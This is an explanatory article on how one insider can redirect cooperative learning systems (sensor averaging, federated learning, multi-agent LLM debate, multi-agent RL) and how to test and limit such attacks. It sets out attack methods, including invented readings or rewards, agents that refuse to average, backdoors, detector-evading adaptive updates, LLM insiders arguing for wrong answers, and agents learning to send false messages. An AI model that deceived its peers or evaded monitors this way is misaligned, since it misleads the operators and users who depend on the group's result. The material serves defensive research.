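# How a single insider can redirect a cooperative learning system, and how to limit it

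## One insider in a group that learns together

In a cooperative learning system, several computers or programs contribute to one result. For example, phones jointly improve the model that suggests words on a keyboard, sensors combine their imperfect measurements into a shared estimate, and copies of a language model debate an exam question before voting on the answer. An aggregation rule, such as a mean, a median or a majority vote, turns the contributions into the result.

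Most cooperative learning systems treat all participants equally and assume they act in good faith. An insider is a legitimate participant that pursues a hidden goal using only the access every participant has. Whether one insider can steer the others depends a good deal on what participants send and how the others use it.

### What the participants send

For example, four temperature sensors in a tank might read 18, 20, 22 and 24 degrees, with no central computer to collect the readings. Each sensor sends its current estimate to other sensors, replaces it with the average of its own estimate and those it receives, and repeats. If every sensor receives estimates from all the others and weights them and its own equally, all four hold 21 after one round. In a sparser network, the process takes longer, and the designer has to balance the weights for the sensors to reach the true mean.

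Consensus learning adds each agent's own data to this averaging. Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016), in *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes*, write the update of agent *i* in round *t* as

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j(t) - \alpha_t d_i(t)$$

Here the *x* are the estimates of the agent and its neighbours, and the *a* are the weights the agent gives them, which are non-negative and sum to one. The last term is a correction, where *d* is the slope of the agent's private cost function and *α* is a step size that shrinks over time. The cost function measures how badly an estimate fits the agent's own data. Each agent therefore moves towards its neighbours' estimates and then a little way towards what its own data favour. Its neighbours see only its estimate. In *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021) study a version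 for agents that learn from rewards. Each agent keeps its rewards private, but it averages the parameters it uses to estimate the team's average reward and long-run prospects with those of its neighbours.

In federated learning, many devices train a shared model through a central server. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) had phone keyboards in mind when they wrote *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. The best training data for a keyboard are what people type, and nobody should be uploading that. The server sends the current model to a random selection of phones, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns the changed parameters, which the server averages, weighting each client by its number of training examples. If three phones with 100, 300 and 600 examples return 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 for a parameter, the new shared value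 is 0.44, most of which comes from the phone with 600 examples. Real updates are much harder to read because they contain so many parameters. One of the small networks that McMahan and colleagues trained to recognise handwritten digits had 1,663,370.

In multi-agent debate, agents contribute text. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) illustrate the procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* by asking two agents how many gems are in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The agents first answer alone. One makes an algebra mistake and answers 225, while the other correctly answers 595. Each then reads the other's working and answers again. The first agent corrects its count of rubies but keeps part of its mistake about the emeralds, and answers 560. After another round, it also answers 595.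 Du and colleagues found that agents nearly always converge like this. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) end their debates with a majority vote on the final answers.

When agents debate, reading each other's answers and revising their own can matter more than the vote. Du and colleagues had three copies of the 2023 ChatGPT debate for two rounds and measured 81.8% accuracy on arithmetic, compared with 67.0% for one copy alone and 69.0% for a majority vote without discussion. On grade-school word problems, the vote alone produced half of the gain. Debate works because agents change their answers when they read a good argument, so an insider can try to sway them in the same way.

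### Honest, mistaken, hostile

The agent that answered 225 was an honest participant, meaning that it followed the agreed procedure. A participant can be honest in this sense even if its data or answers are poor. A sensor next to the heater is honest, and so is a phone whose owner types in an unusual dialect. McMahan and colleagues expect any one user's data to be unrepresentative of the population, so a strange contribution doesn't prove bad intent.

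An insider can try to redirect the group or to disrupt it. Redirection means the group ends up doing or believing what the insider chose, as when the sensors settled on 25. Disruption means the group performs worse or fails to agree, without being led to any particular outcome. Figura and colleagues make this distinction when they ask whether an adversary can prevent the agents from converging or, worse, lead them to optimise an objective of its choosing. Ju and colleagues test disruption in a number game, where the agents try to meet at one point on a line and the insider succeeds if the others never do. They test redirection in debates, where the insider promotes a particular wrong option.

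Researchers on federated learning distinguish untargeted from targeted attacks, which roughly correspond to disruption and redirection. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) treats the two as ends of a continuum. An attack that ruins a model for everyone except a small group of clients has features of both. The distinction matters for detection because, as Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) point out in *CARVY-FL*, an untargeted attack lowers accuracy on ordinary data, which gives the operator a chance to react. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen, leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged, so an operator who monitors only that accuracy will miss it.

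An outside attacker tampers with prompts, machines or communication channels, and passwords and encryption help against that. The insider in the work of Ju and colleagues has only the interface of a normal agent: it reads what its neighbours send, writes messages and declares an answer. The other agents expect its messages, which have the right form. In one debate, the agents had to say what Python's sum function returns for the list 1, 2, 3, 4. The insider argued for 12, describing the function correctly but giving the wrong total. An honest agent that had answered 10 in the previous round switched to 12.

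In the tank example, an insider can redirect the group with one false reading. If the fourth sensor is trying to make the group settle on 25, it can report 40 and follow the procedure faithfully from then on, because the mean of 18, 20, 22 and 40 is 25. Sundaram and Gharesifard prove a general version for any procedure that always finds the best answer when everyone is honest. They assume that the private cost functions are convex (bowl-shaped) with limited slopes but otherwise arbitrary. A single adversary can then bring all the others to any value it chooses by running the procedure with an invented cost function in place of its own. Nobody can detect the swap, because an honest agent could have had the invented function.

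That proof makes the attack easier by assuming the adversary knows the others' functions, which it needs to work out the right lie, and by putting no limit on which functions are plausible. If everyone knows that the tank never goes above 30 degrees, a claim of 40 exposes the insider, and the highest mean the insider can reach with a believable claim is 22.5.

So far the insider has told everyone the same thing, but it might instead tell one neighbour 40 and another 10. A Byzantine participant may behave arbitrarily, including by sending different messages to different neighbours. Sundaram and Gharesifard call an adversary "malicious" if it must send all its neighbours the same false value, as on a radio channel that everyone hears, and "Byzantine" if it can send each one a different value over a separate link. The communication links determine which kind an insider can be. In a debate where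 every agent reads the same transcript, an insider has to send everyone the same message. A federated client reports only to the server, so it has no neighbours to send conflicting values to, though it can still send the server any numbers it likes.

### Agreement on what, exactly?

If one participant may tell different members different things, the honest ones first have to agree on what it said. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) shows when they can. The result holds when every participant can message every other directly, delivery is reliable, and recipients know who sent each message. Under these assumptions, a group with B Byzantine participants can reach exact agreement if and only if it has at least 3B + 1 members, so tolerating one Byzantine participant takes at least four members. According to the summary by Pease and colleagues, engineers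 had generally assumed until then that three processors were enough to cope with one faulty processor.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) shows why three generals are too few to reach agreement when one may be a traitor. A commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who then compare notes. Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 reports that the order was "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 cannot tell which. Because the commander may be loyal, Lieutenant 1 has to attack. But if the commander is the traitor, Lieutenant 2 really did hear "retreat" and by the same reasoning has to retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things. The paper also proves that approximate agreement, such as getting the lieutenants to attack within ten minutes of each other, is just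 as hard.

A fourth participant and a second round of messages solve the problem. Suppose the fourth sensor is the insider, and it tells two of the others that it reads 40 and the third that it reads 10. The three honest sensors repeat to one another what they heard, so each holds the same three reports, 40, 40 and 10, and records the majority value, 40. If all three reports had differed, each would have recorded a blank. The honest sensors also record one another's readings correctly, because the insider can falsify only one of the three reports that each receives about another. For larger B, the procedure needs B + 1 rounds.

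The sensors now agree exactly. They all record 40 for the fourth sensor and average 18, 20, 22 and 40 to get 25, the value the insider wanted from the start.

The theorem still holds, because Pease and colleagues require only that the honest participants record the same value for a faulty participant, and that value may be arbitrary. Averaging or filtering comes afterwards. Lamport and colleagues also want a guarantee that a few traitors cannot make the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but they call this condition "hard to formalize" and do not try to formalize it. Instead, they suggest combining the reports by a robust method such as a majority vote. A few traitors can then tip the decision only if the loyal generals were almost evenly split, in which case, they argue, neither choice could be called bad.

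The argument is reasonable for generals but much weaker for a debate about gems, because when honest agents split evenly between 560 and 595, one of the answers is still wrong. The argument also depends on the loyal generals' opinions being fixed before the vote, whereas debating agents revise theirs after reading what the insider wrote. Cryptographic signatures remove the 3B + 1 requirement by preventing anyone from misreporting what someone else said, but an insider can still sign its own false reading.

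Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, apply the condition to language-model agents, and their experiments show another limit. The theorem establishes that some procedure reaches agreement, but agents instructed to cooperate may not be following one. With no Byzantine agent present, fifteen copies of a small Llama model agreed on a whole number in 60% to 90% of runs, depending on the settings, with ten runs per setting. Anand and Pappas count a run as a success if all honest agents hold the same number, whichever number it is. They also describe the condition as giving the honest agents a strict majority, but it requires more than that, since two honest participants out of three are a majority and can still fail to agree.

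### Three questions to ask of any system

Because agreement alone settles so little, anyone evaluating a real system has to ask how much one contribution can influence the group, whether the other members can check it, and whether its effect lasts.

An insider's influence depends first on how many participants there are. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* says that an adversary with a single client may be insignificant among millions of phones but have an enormous impact when the clients are a few organisations, such as hospitals. An insider can also have more influence than its share of the group suggests. A federated client can size its update so that the average lands where it wants, and an averaging agent that never moves its own estimate can draw all the others to it. In the debates of Ju and colleagues, the final vote counted only the honest agents' answers, yet the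 insider still turned most of the majorities. A more useful measure is the most that one participant can change the result, which some designs cap. Nakada and colleagues sort clients into separate groups, train one model per group and decide by a vote among the models' answers. A bad client can then corrupt at most one vote, which cuts the right answer's lead by no more than two votes.

A contribution is easiest to check when it carries its own evidence. Anyone can recount the gems, but nobody else can check what a phone's owner typed, because the system is designed to keep that text on the phone. Many federated systems also use secure aggregation, in which clients disguise their updates with random masks that cancel out in the total. *DisAgg* (2026) explains that the server then learns the sum and nothing about any single update. This protects users from a prying server, but it also makes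 an insider harder to catch. *CQSA* (2026) lists the inability to see individual updates as a limit on detecting Byzantine behaviour. Even when others could check a contribution, they may not do so, as with the agent that accepted 12 as the sum of 1, 2, 3 and 4.

How long the effect lasts depends partly on how often the insider takes part. A system that samples a few thousand phones from hundreds of millions will rarely pick the same one twice during training, whereas an organisation in a small federation usually takes part in every round and can adjust its attack as it goes. The duration also depends on whether anything pulls the group back afterwards. Nothing pulls back sensors that only average, because their original readings are gone from the calculation. Agents that keep consulting their own data are pulled back towards it, though more weakly as the step size shrinks. In a debate, the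 damage may end with the vote unless someone keeps the answers. Du and colleagues propose using debates to generate training data for further models, which would then be trained on any answer an insider had planted.

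## How to test whether an insider can redirect the group

When four sensors average their readings, a tester can calculate how far one of them can move the result. Nobody can do that calculation for a debate between language models or a network with a million parameters, so the tester has to put an insider in the group and observe what happens. The results mean little without a record of how the same group behaves when every member is honest.

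### The runs

The tester first writes down the outcome the insider wants, precisely enough for a program to check, such as the sensors settling within half a degree of 25 or the debate ending on option C. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) counts a targeted attack on language-model agents as successful only if their combined answer matches one the attacker chose. Only a match is evidence of redirection. It helps to draw a new target at random from the wrong answers for each run, because a group may make a common mistake on its own.

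The next step is to run the group with no insider. An honest participant should take the insider's place, because changing the group's size can itself affect how well it does. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* by replacing their attacker with an extra cooperative agent. Sometimes this baseline is almost enough on its own to show that the insider caused the result. In *Believed but Not Said* (2026), a study of group discussions between language models, the planted false answer hardly ever appeared without an adversary, but with one adversary, an average of 44.8% of the honest agents privately held it at the end.

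The next run uses a participant that is honest but mistaken, such as a sensor next to the heater, or a debater that sincerely calculated 560 gems and will back down if someone points out the error. A faulty sensor that reads 40 moves the tank's mean to 25, just as a lying one would, so a single run is not enough to distinguish them. Many runs with different targets are enough, because a capable insider will keep hitting the target and a faulty sensor will usually miss it. If the insider does no better than the mistaken participant, the group has a problem with errors in general, and looking for malicious participants won't solve it.

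Only then does the insider go in, with the same tasks, models and starting conditions as before.

### What to count

The main result is how often the target outcome occurs with an insider, minus how often it occurs without one. This result depends on whose answers are counted. In *MADBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on multi-agent debate, three compromised agents out of five gave the same wrong answer and captured the group's final output in 28.30% of cases. Yet at most 3.26% of the honest agents that began with the right answer switched to a wrong one. The attackers mostly succeeded without persuading honest agents, which is much harder for one insider than for a majority. In *Believed but Not Said*, honest agents facing three adversaries held the false answer privately far more often than they endorsed it publicly, so a tester who reads only the transcript will undercount the agents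 that adopted it.

Overall accuracy can also mislead a tester about ordinary performance. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on data in which one of the ten classes had ten times as many examples as any other. Under attack, its overall accuracy was 48%, but the average of the ten classes' accuracies was only 27%, because the largest class raised the overall figure.

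To test how well a detector identifies insiders, the tester counts both the insiders it misses and the honest participants it wrongly flags. Suppose a detector catches the insider nine times in ten and wrongly flags one honest participant in ten. In a group of one insider and nine honest members, it will flag an average of 0.9 insiders and 0.9 honest members, so half of the members it flags are honest. The count should also include the run with the mistaken participant, because a detector that removes every unusual member looks excellent when all the honest members are alike.

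The tester also has to repeat the honest run with the defence switched on, to measure the defence's drawbacks when nobody attacks. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) asks for this, along with a record of what the defence depends on, such as clean validation data or prior knowledge of the attack. (In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different information about the same people.) Extra computing time is often the smallest drawback. Tusar and Sazid (2026), in *When Does Trust Help?*, measured 8 to 10 seconds of extra server time for their own defence, on top of about 230 seconds of training.

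All of these rates need to be measured over enough runs to be reliable. Tusar and Sazid first estimated the success rate of one attack at 36% from three runs, then at 48% from six.

### Equal losses, different outcomes

In an invented example, a group of agents answers 200 questions, each with one right option and three wrong ones. For each question, the tester has already picked one wrong option at random as the insider's target.

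| Run | Right answer | Target answer | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insider | 160 | 14 | 26 |
| Honest but mistaken participant | 150 | 17 | 33 |
| Attack A | 130 | 24 | 46 |
| Attack B | 130 | 62 | 8 |

Both attacks cut accuracy from 80% to 65%, but only attack B shows evidence of redirection. The target is one of three wrong options, so it should collect about a third of the errors by chance. Under attack A, the number of target answers rises from 14 to 24, which is still about a third of the 70 errors. The attack has made the group less accurate without steering it toward the target. Under attack B, the target collects 62 of the 70 errors, which chance cannot explain.

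An insider can also redirect a group with no loss of accuracy. Tusar and Sazid study ten clients that jointly train a model to spot attacks in network traffic. Their malicious clients plant a backdoor, so that hostile traffic carrying a certain trigger passes as harmless. Strengthening the trigger raised the backdoor's success rate against an undefended model from 40% to nearly 100%, while ordinary performance stayed flat. On another dataset, the backdoor worked only 33% of the time with no defence and almost always with one. The undefended model's rate was low because it was a poor classifier, not because it resisted the attack, which is another reason to report backdoor success and ordinary performance together.

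### Two experiments on agreement

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent a starting number between 0 and 50 and allowed the group up to 50 rounds to agree on one. Every agent saw every proposal, with a short justification, and the game stopped once two-thirds of all agents voted to stop. Agreement was valid if all the honest agents held the same number and at least one of them had started with it. The agents were copies of the open model Qwen3, in its 8 and 14 billion parameter versions.

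Across 600 runs with no Byzantine agent, only 41.6% ended in valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% for the larger model and 15.8% for the smaller one, and it was lower in groups of sixteen (33.3%) than in groups of four (46.6%). The larger model reached valid agreement in 75.4% of runs when its prompt said that everyone was honest, and in 59.1% when the prompt warned that some agents might be Byzantine. A warning is about the simplest defence there is, but valid agreement was 16 points lower with it even though nobody was attacking. The reassurance in the other prompt may account for part of that gap.

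Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four Byzantine agents to eight honest copies of the larger model and ran each setup 25 times. A single Byzantine agent was enough to make agreement collapse. Nearly all the failed runs ran out of time, and the honest agents seldom settled on an invalid number. The voting rule probably made stalling easier. With four Byzantine agents in a group of twelve, stopping takes eight votes, so if all four refuse, every honest agent has to vote to stop.

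One agent may still be able to redirect such a group. The Byzantine agents had instructions to prevent agreement and had no number of their own to promote. If one of them had steered the group to whichever honest agent's starting number it preferred, the run would have counted as valid. Also, an outcome that never occurs in 25 runs may still have a true rate of up to about 13%, by the 95% interval that Berdoz and colleagues use.

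Sun and colleagues ran a similar game with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Three honest agents and one insider stand at whole-number positions between 0 and 20, and the honest agents have ten rounds to gather at the same position. Prompts made each honest agent stubborn, suggestible or neutral. The researchers tested all ten combinations of these traits, with 50 runs per combination for each kind of insider.

| Fourth agent | Honest agents met | Average rounds |
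|---|---|---|
| Neutral (no insider) | 95% | 4.32 |
| Insider with a hostile prompt | 86% | 4.56 |
| Insider trained by reinforcement learning | 83% | 4.91 |

With 500 runs in each row, the drop from 95% is far too large to be due to chance, but the three-point difference between the two insiders could be. The trained insider is rewarded for keeping the honest agents apart, wherever they are. Sun and colleagues report how often and how fast the agents met, but not where. Their results, like those of Berdoz and colleagues, therefore measure disruption and don't show whether the same insider could bring the others to a place it chose.

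The averages also hide some odd results. Two stubborn agents and a neutral one met in 82% of runs with no insider, 92% with the prompted insider and 96% with the trained one. Three neutral agents met in 84% of runs with the prompted insider. Some of this may be noise, since each figure comes from 50 runs. But stubborn, honest agents seem to have disrupted the group about as much as a hostile one did, so a tester who saw only the 82% might have wrongly suspected an attack.

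### An insider that knows the defence

Suppose the tank's operator rejects all readings above 30. A test insider that always reports 40 will fail every time, so the rule will look perfect, even though a report of 30 would still be accepted and shift the mean. Only an adaptive attacker, which knows the defence and adjusts to it, will reveal this weakness.

Khan and colleagues show how large the difference can be for FLDetector, a defence that predicts each client's next update from its history and removes clients that stray too far from the prediction. On slightly noisy versions of two simple image collections, it caught every malicious client and flagged no honest ones. On FEMNIST, where each client holds one real person's handwriting, it missed every malicious client because honest updates vary so much that malicious ones don't stand out. They then designed an attack whose updates deviate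 from the prediction about as much as ordinary updates do. On handwritten digits, one of the collections where the detector had been perfect, it missed every malicious client in one test and flagged 40% of the honest ones. These attacks aimed only to lower accuracy, but an insider with a specific target could try to hide in the same way.

A failed adaptive attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. Tusar and Sazid trained an attacker to look normal to their filter, and its backdoor worked no better than the standard attacker's (39% against 40%). They argue that imitating honest clients interferes with planting the backdoor. That may be right, but a different attacker might manage both.

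Some tests instead unfairly favour the defence by giving it details of the attack. When Tusar and Sazid gave their filter the attacker's exact trigger, which a real operator would not have, the backdoor's success rate fell from 49% to 12%.

### Are the published tests any good?

Researchers have argued for years about how vulnerable federated learning is to attack. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) concluded that it is highly robust in practice, even with simple defences that add little overhead. The paper concentrated on untargeted attacks, so its conclusion is about disruption and gives little reassurance about backdoors.

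Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on defences and found that many used easy tests. About 30% used only MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that is hard to poison. One standard defence lost less than a point of accuracy on MNIST but up to 50 points on colour photographs when a fifth of the clients were malicious. Around 40% of the papers relied on simple attacks, such as swapping labels.

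Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* that papers on attacks have overstated how well their methods work, too. Many assume that the attacker takes part in every round. If a server picks 10 of 100 clients at random each round, the chance that it picks a given client in five consecutive rounds is 1 in 100,000. When Chen and colleagues sampled clients at random and gave them uneven data and unreliable connections, several backdoors still worked well on images and text, but success varied widely between datasets and often from one round to the next. One attack on shopping records worked best at a setting where ordinary accuracy collapsed, which any operator would notice. They recommend averaging the success rate over the last tenth of training and reporting how much it fluctuates, along with ordinary accuracy. Their objection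 to assuming constant participation doesn't apply to small federations of organisations such as hospitals.

The most recent critique, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, examines backdoors in which several clients each hold part of the trigger, a small pattern in an image. Earlier papers concluded that dividing the trigger strengthens the backdoor, but they compared four attackers holding one piece each with one attacker holding the whole pattern, so the number of attackers changed too. Lian and colleagues tested the two changes separately in 875 training runs. Adding attackers raised the success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 points on average, depending on the setting. Dividing the pattern among the same attackers, with both versions equally well tuned, changed the rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points.

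Another of their results matters more for someone worried about a single insider. One attacker that contributed four times came within 6.1 points of four attackers that contributed once each. A test with "one insider" is therefore hard to interpret unless it also reports how often that insider took part and how much weight its contributions carried.

Lian and colleagues also found that 12 of the 19 attack studies they reviewed never measured the backdoor after the attackers had left, so those studies cannot show whether it lasts. None of 15 papers that used the divided trigger as a test case checked whether one piece works alone. In the new experiments it often did, and the best single piece typically reached 86% of the full pattern's success rate. A defence could therefore disable the pattern the tester is looking for and leave a working piece behind. Lian and colleagues could rule this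 out for the repairs they tried only because they tested the pieces.

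## Consensus learning: how one agent that never updates sets the result

In the tank example, a report of 40 degrees exposes the insider if everyone knows the tank never goes above 30. The insider can avoid detection by reporting 25 in every round and ignoring what the other sensors send. The others then drift to 25 without ever receiving an implausible reading. If the insider keeps reporting 30 instead, they drift to 30.

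### Why the others move to the fixed value

In plain repeated averaging, agent *i* computes its next estimate as

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

where *a* is the weight that agent *i* gives to agent *j*'s estimate. Suppose five agents all receive one another's estimates and every weight is 1/5. Four honest agents start at 0 and the fifth agent starts at 10. If the fifth is honest too, all five hold 2 after one round and stay there. If it is an insider that stays at 10, the honest agents move to 2 in the first round, 3.6 in the second and 4.88 in the third.

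In each round, an honest agent averages four copies of the honest estimate with one value of 10. It therefore moves a fifth of the way to 10, and the gap shrinks by a factor of 0.8. After *t* rounds the honest agents hold

$$x(t) = 10\,(1 - 0.8^t)$$

which is about 8.9 after ten rounds and 9.9 after twenty. Their starting point hardly matters. If all four had started at −50, they would still hold 9.3 after twenty rounds.

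By refusing to average, the insider increases its share of the result from a fifth to the whole. The final value is a weighted average of the starting values, and each agent's weight in it, *q*, measures that agent's influence. These influences add up to one and satisfy

$$q_j = \sum_i q_i\,a_{ij}$$

so an agent is influential if influential agents give it weight. In an honest group of five, everyone's influence is 1/5. Once the insider gives weight only to itself, each honest agent gets its influence from the four honest agents alone, at a fifth of each. Its influence then has to equal four-fifths of itself, which is possible only if it is zero.

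A larger group takes longer to reach the same result. With equal weights, the gap halves about every three rounds for five agents and about every 69 rounds for 100. Distance from the insider also slows convergence. If the five agents form a chain with the insider at one end, and each honest agent averages equally over itself and its neighbours, the gap eventually shrinks by only about 5% a round.

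None of this requires bad intent. A sensor whose receiver has failed will pull the group to its own reading in the same way.

### Their own data do not hold the honest agents back

Sundaram and Gharesifard prove that if one agent keeps its value fixed, all the honest agents converge to that value, whatever their private cost functions favour and despite the corrections they make from their own data. They compare this to "stubborn" agents, which researchers use to model people attached to their first opinion.

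The proof assumes that a path runs from the insider to every honest agent, possibly through other agents. The step size, which scales the corrections, must shrink to zero. The slopes of the cost functions must be bounded, and the weights that agents give their neighbours must not approach zero. The result covers estimates of a single number over a network with fixed links.

To see why the step size matters, give each of the four honest agents the cost function |*x*|, which is lowest at 0 and has a slope of 1 everywhere above it. With the insider at 10 and a constant step size *α*, an honest agent at *x* moves to 0.8*x* + 2 − *α*. It comes to rest at

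$$x = 10 - 5\alpha$$

A step size of 1 would hold the honest agents at 5, and a step size of 0.1 would hold them at 9.5. If the step size is 1/*t* in round *t*, the honest agents are about 0.05 short of the insider's value after a hundred rounds, because the correction has shrunk almost to zero while the averaging is as strong as before.

If designers kept the step size large, honest agents with different data would never agree exactly. The standard proof that an honest group finds the best answer requires the step sizes to have an infinite sum, so that the agents can reach that answer from any starting point. It also requires the squares of the step sizes to have a finite sum, which forces the steps to shrink to zero. The shrinking steps that let an honest group settle also give the insider complete control.

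An agent that never updates doesn't need to know anything about the others' data, unlike an insider that invents a cost function, but it is easier to catch. Sundaram and Gharesifard think a suitable mechanism could plausibly detect a value that never changes. In the five-agent example, every agent sees all the estimates and knows the weights, so the others can work out that the fifth agent should have reported about 2 in the second round. An honest agent's private correction could explain a small deviation, up to the step size times the steepest allowed slope, but not a report of 10. Once the honest agents have reached 10, the fifth agent's report matches theirs and this check no longer detects it. The check is also much harder in a sparse network, because an agent's neighbours may not know what it received.

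### Learning from rewards nobody else can see

Figura and colleagues show how the same omission can corrupt agents that learn by trial and error. They attack an algorithm that Kaiqing Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018. In it, all agents see the state of their environment and one another's actions, but each sees only its own reward. The agents are supposed to maximise the team's average reward over time, with later rewards counting for less.

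No agent can compute that average alone, so each keeps two estimates that it shares with its neighbours. One, with parameters *λ*, predicts the team's average reward for a given state and set of actions. The other, with parameters *v*, predicts the long-run value *V* of being in a state, and researchers call it the critic. The agent also has a policy, called the actor, which sets the probability of each action it can take. In each round, an honest agent does the following:

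1. It observes the new state, everyone's actions and its own reward.
2. It adjusts *λ* so that the predicted team reward moves slightly towards its own reward.
3. It adjusts *v* in the same spirit, by comparing the value it had predicted for the old state with its own reward plus the discounted value of the new state.
4. It adjusts its policy, making the action it just took more likely if the result was better than predicted and less likely if it was worse.
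5. It sends *λ* and *v* to its neighbours and replaces its own with a weighted average of theirs and its own.

The agent judges whether a result was better than predicted by computing

$$\Delta = \bar r(\lambda) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where *r̄* is the estimated team reward, *γ* is the discount, and *s* and *s′* are the old and new states. Its own reward does not appear in this formula. The agent's private reward affects its policy only through the shared estimates, which is sensible in an honest team because it stops each agent from acting selfishly. Averaging blends everyone's adjustments, so the estimates come to reflect the whole team's rewards.

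The insider does everything on the list except the averaging. Its *λ* and *v* therefore develop as if it were learning alone and settle on the best available fit to its own reward. The honest agents keep averaging, so their estimates converge to one another's and to the insider's. Figura and colleagues prove both parts for any fixed set of policies, and conclude that all the agents end up estimating the insider's reward, which the honest agents mistake for the team's.

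Suppose one combination of actions gives each of four honest agents a reward of −1 and the insider a reward of +1. The true team average is −0.6, so an honest team would learn to avoid that combination. But the insider's estimate settles at +1, and averaging pulls the honest agents' estimates to +1 as well. The honest agents still lose a point whenever the combination occurs and lower their estimates slightly each time, but these adjustments shrink until they are too small to counteract the averaging. When the honest agents update their policies, they use the estimate of +1 and learn to take the harmful actions more often.

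The policies change more slowly than the estimates, so the estimates can settle before the policies move far. Figura and colleagues conclude that the whole group's policies converge to a local maximum of the insider's objective, within the accuracy of the estimates. The insider can also invent its rewards, and so make the others pursue any goal it can express as a reward. They cannot check whether its rewards are real because all rewards are private.

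An insider could also invent a reward and still do the averaging. In the example above, it would have to claim that the harmful combination earned it 9 points, because four losses of 1 and a gain of 9 average +1. A limit on believable rewards would expose that lie, just as the 30-degree limit exposes a report of 40. An insider that skips the averaging doesn't need to exaggerate.

### What the grid-world test shows

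Figura and colleagues tried the attack with five agents on a six-by-six grid. Each agent could move one cell in any of four directions or stay put. Its reward was higher the closer it was to its own target cell, with a penalty for collisions. All the agents could communicate, and the honest ones used weights of 1/5, as in the averaging example. Training lasted 200 episodes of up to 1,000 steps each, from random starting positions.

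Without an insider, all five agents learned to reach their targets. With one, only the insider reached its target, and the other four performed poorly.

The theorem doesn't cover this test. It assumes that the estimates are linear, meaning weighted sums of fixed features that all agents share, but the agents in the test used neural networks with two hidden layers. The attack may carry over, because agents that copy all of the insider's parameters will compute exactly the insider's estimates, whatever the network's architecture. But nobody has proved that the parameters will settle when agents use neural networks, so the evidence for that case is the simulation.

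A more serious limitation is that the insider reached its target in both runs. The other agents could help it only by staying out of its way, so an honest agent serving the insider's goal had almost nothing to do. The simulation mainly shows four agents neglecting their own goals, which is also what disruption would look like. A goal that required the others' cooperation, such as gathering all five agents in one corner, would have tested redirection much better.

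A longer test the same year came closer to this. Figura, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, used the same size of grid and the same number of agents, but trained them for 10,000 episodes of 20 steps and averaged the results of five runs. They compared an honest team with teams containing one of three bad agents:

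| Fifth agent | What it sends | Undefended honest agents |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Estimates of its own reward, without averaging | Maximise the greedy agent's objective and do poorly on their own |
| Faulty | The same parameters in every round | Do poorly |
| Strategic | Estimates trained on the negative of the honest agents' average reward | Learn to minimise their own returns |

The strategic agent provides the best evidence of redirection, because the honest agents learned to do the opposite of what their rewards favoured. If they had only lost track of their goals, they would have acted aimlessly. The strategic agent kept a second critic for its own use, so that it could pursue its own target while misleading the others. It also needed to know the honest agents' rewards, which the algorithm is designed to keep private, so it had more access than an ordinary participant. The honest agents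 withstood all three attacks when they discarded extreme contributions.

### Lying to a team that has stopped learning

The insider in these experiments corrupts what the others learn. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied a team that had already learned to cooperate by exchanging messages. They replaced one member with an agent that was trained to maximise its own reward, but not instructed to lie, while the others' policies stayed fixed.

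In the first of three tasks, six agents explored a map and earned a reward for each cell they were the first to visit. In the second, only cells in one half of the map counted. In the third, sixteen agents had to reach assigned cells without blocking one another. As a control, Blumenkamp and Prorok tested a self-interested agent that couldn't send messages to the team. The table gives the average return per cooperative agent, then the self-interested agent's return.

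| Task | Honest team | Insider silent | Insider sends messages | After the team retrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore the whole map | 67.1 | 58.6 / 45.5 | 45.6 / 103.7 | 60.8 / 32.9 |
| Explore one half | 52.9 | 47.5 / 27.6 | 34.8 / 90.9 | 50.8 / 10.4 |
| Reach assigned cells | 29.1 | 28.0 / 17.8 | 8.9 / 37.7 | 27.1 / 5.6 |

A selfish insider takes cells from its teammates even if it sends no messages, so the right comparison is with a silent insider. Sending messages more than doubled the insider's return in every task, and more than tripled it in the second. The silent insider's results in the third task varied a lot between episodes, so the size of that gain is less certain.

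Blumenkamp and Prorok also trained a separate network to reconstruct what each agent had observed from the message it sent. The cooperative agents' messages matched their observations, while the insider's were false and misled the others about which cells the team had visited. When the agents had no resource to compete for, messages made no difference to performance. *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (2023) placed one self-interested agent among three cooperative ones and, as a control, required it to send correct messages. The team then did about as well as when that agent sent none, so most of the harm came from its false messages.

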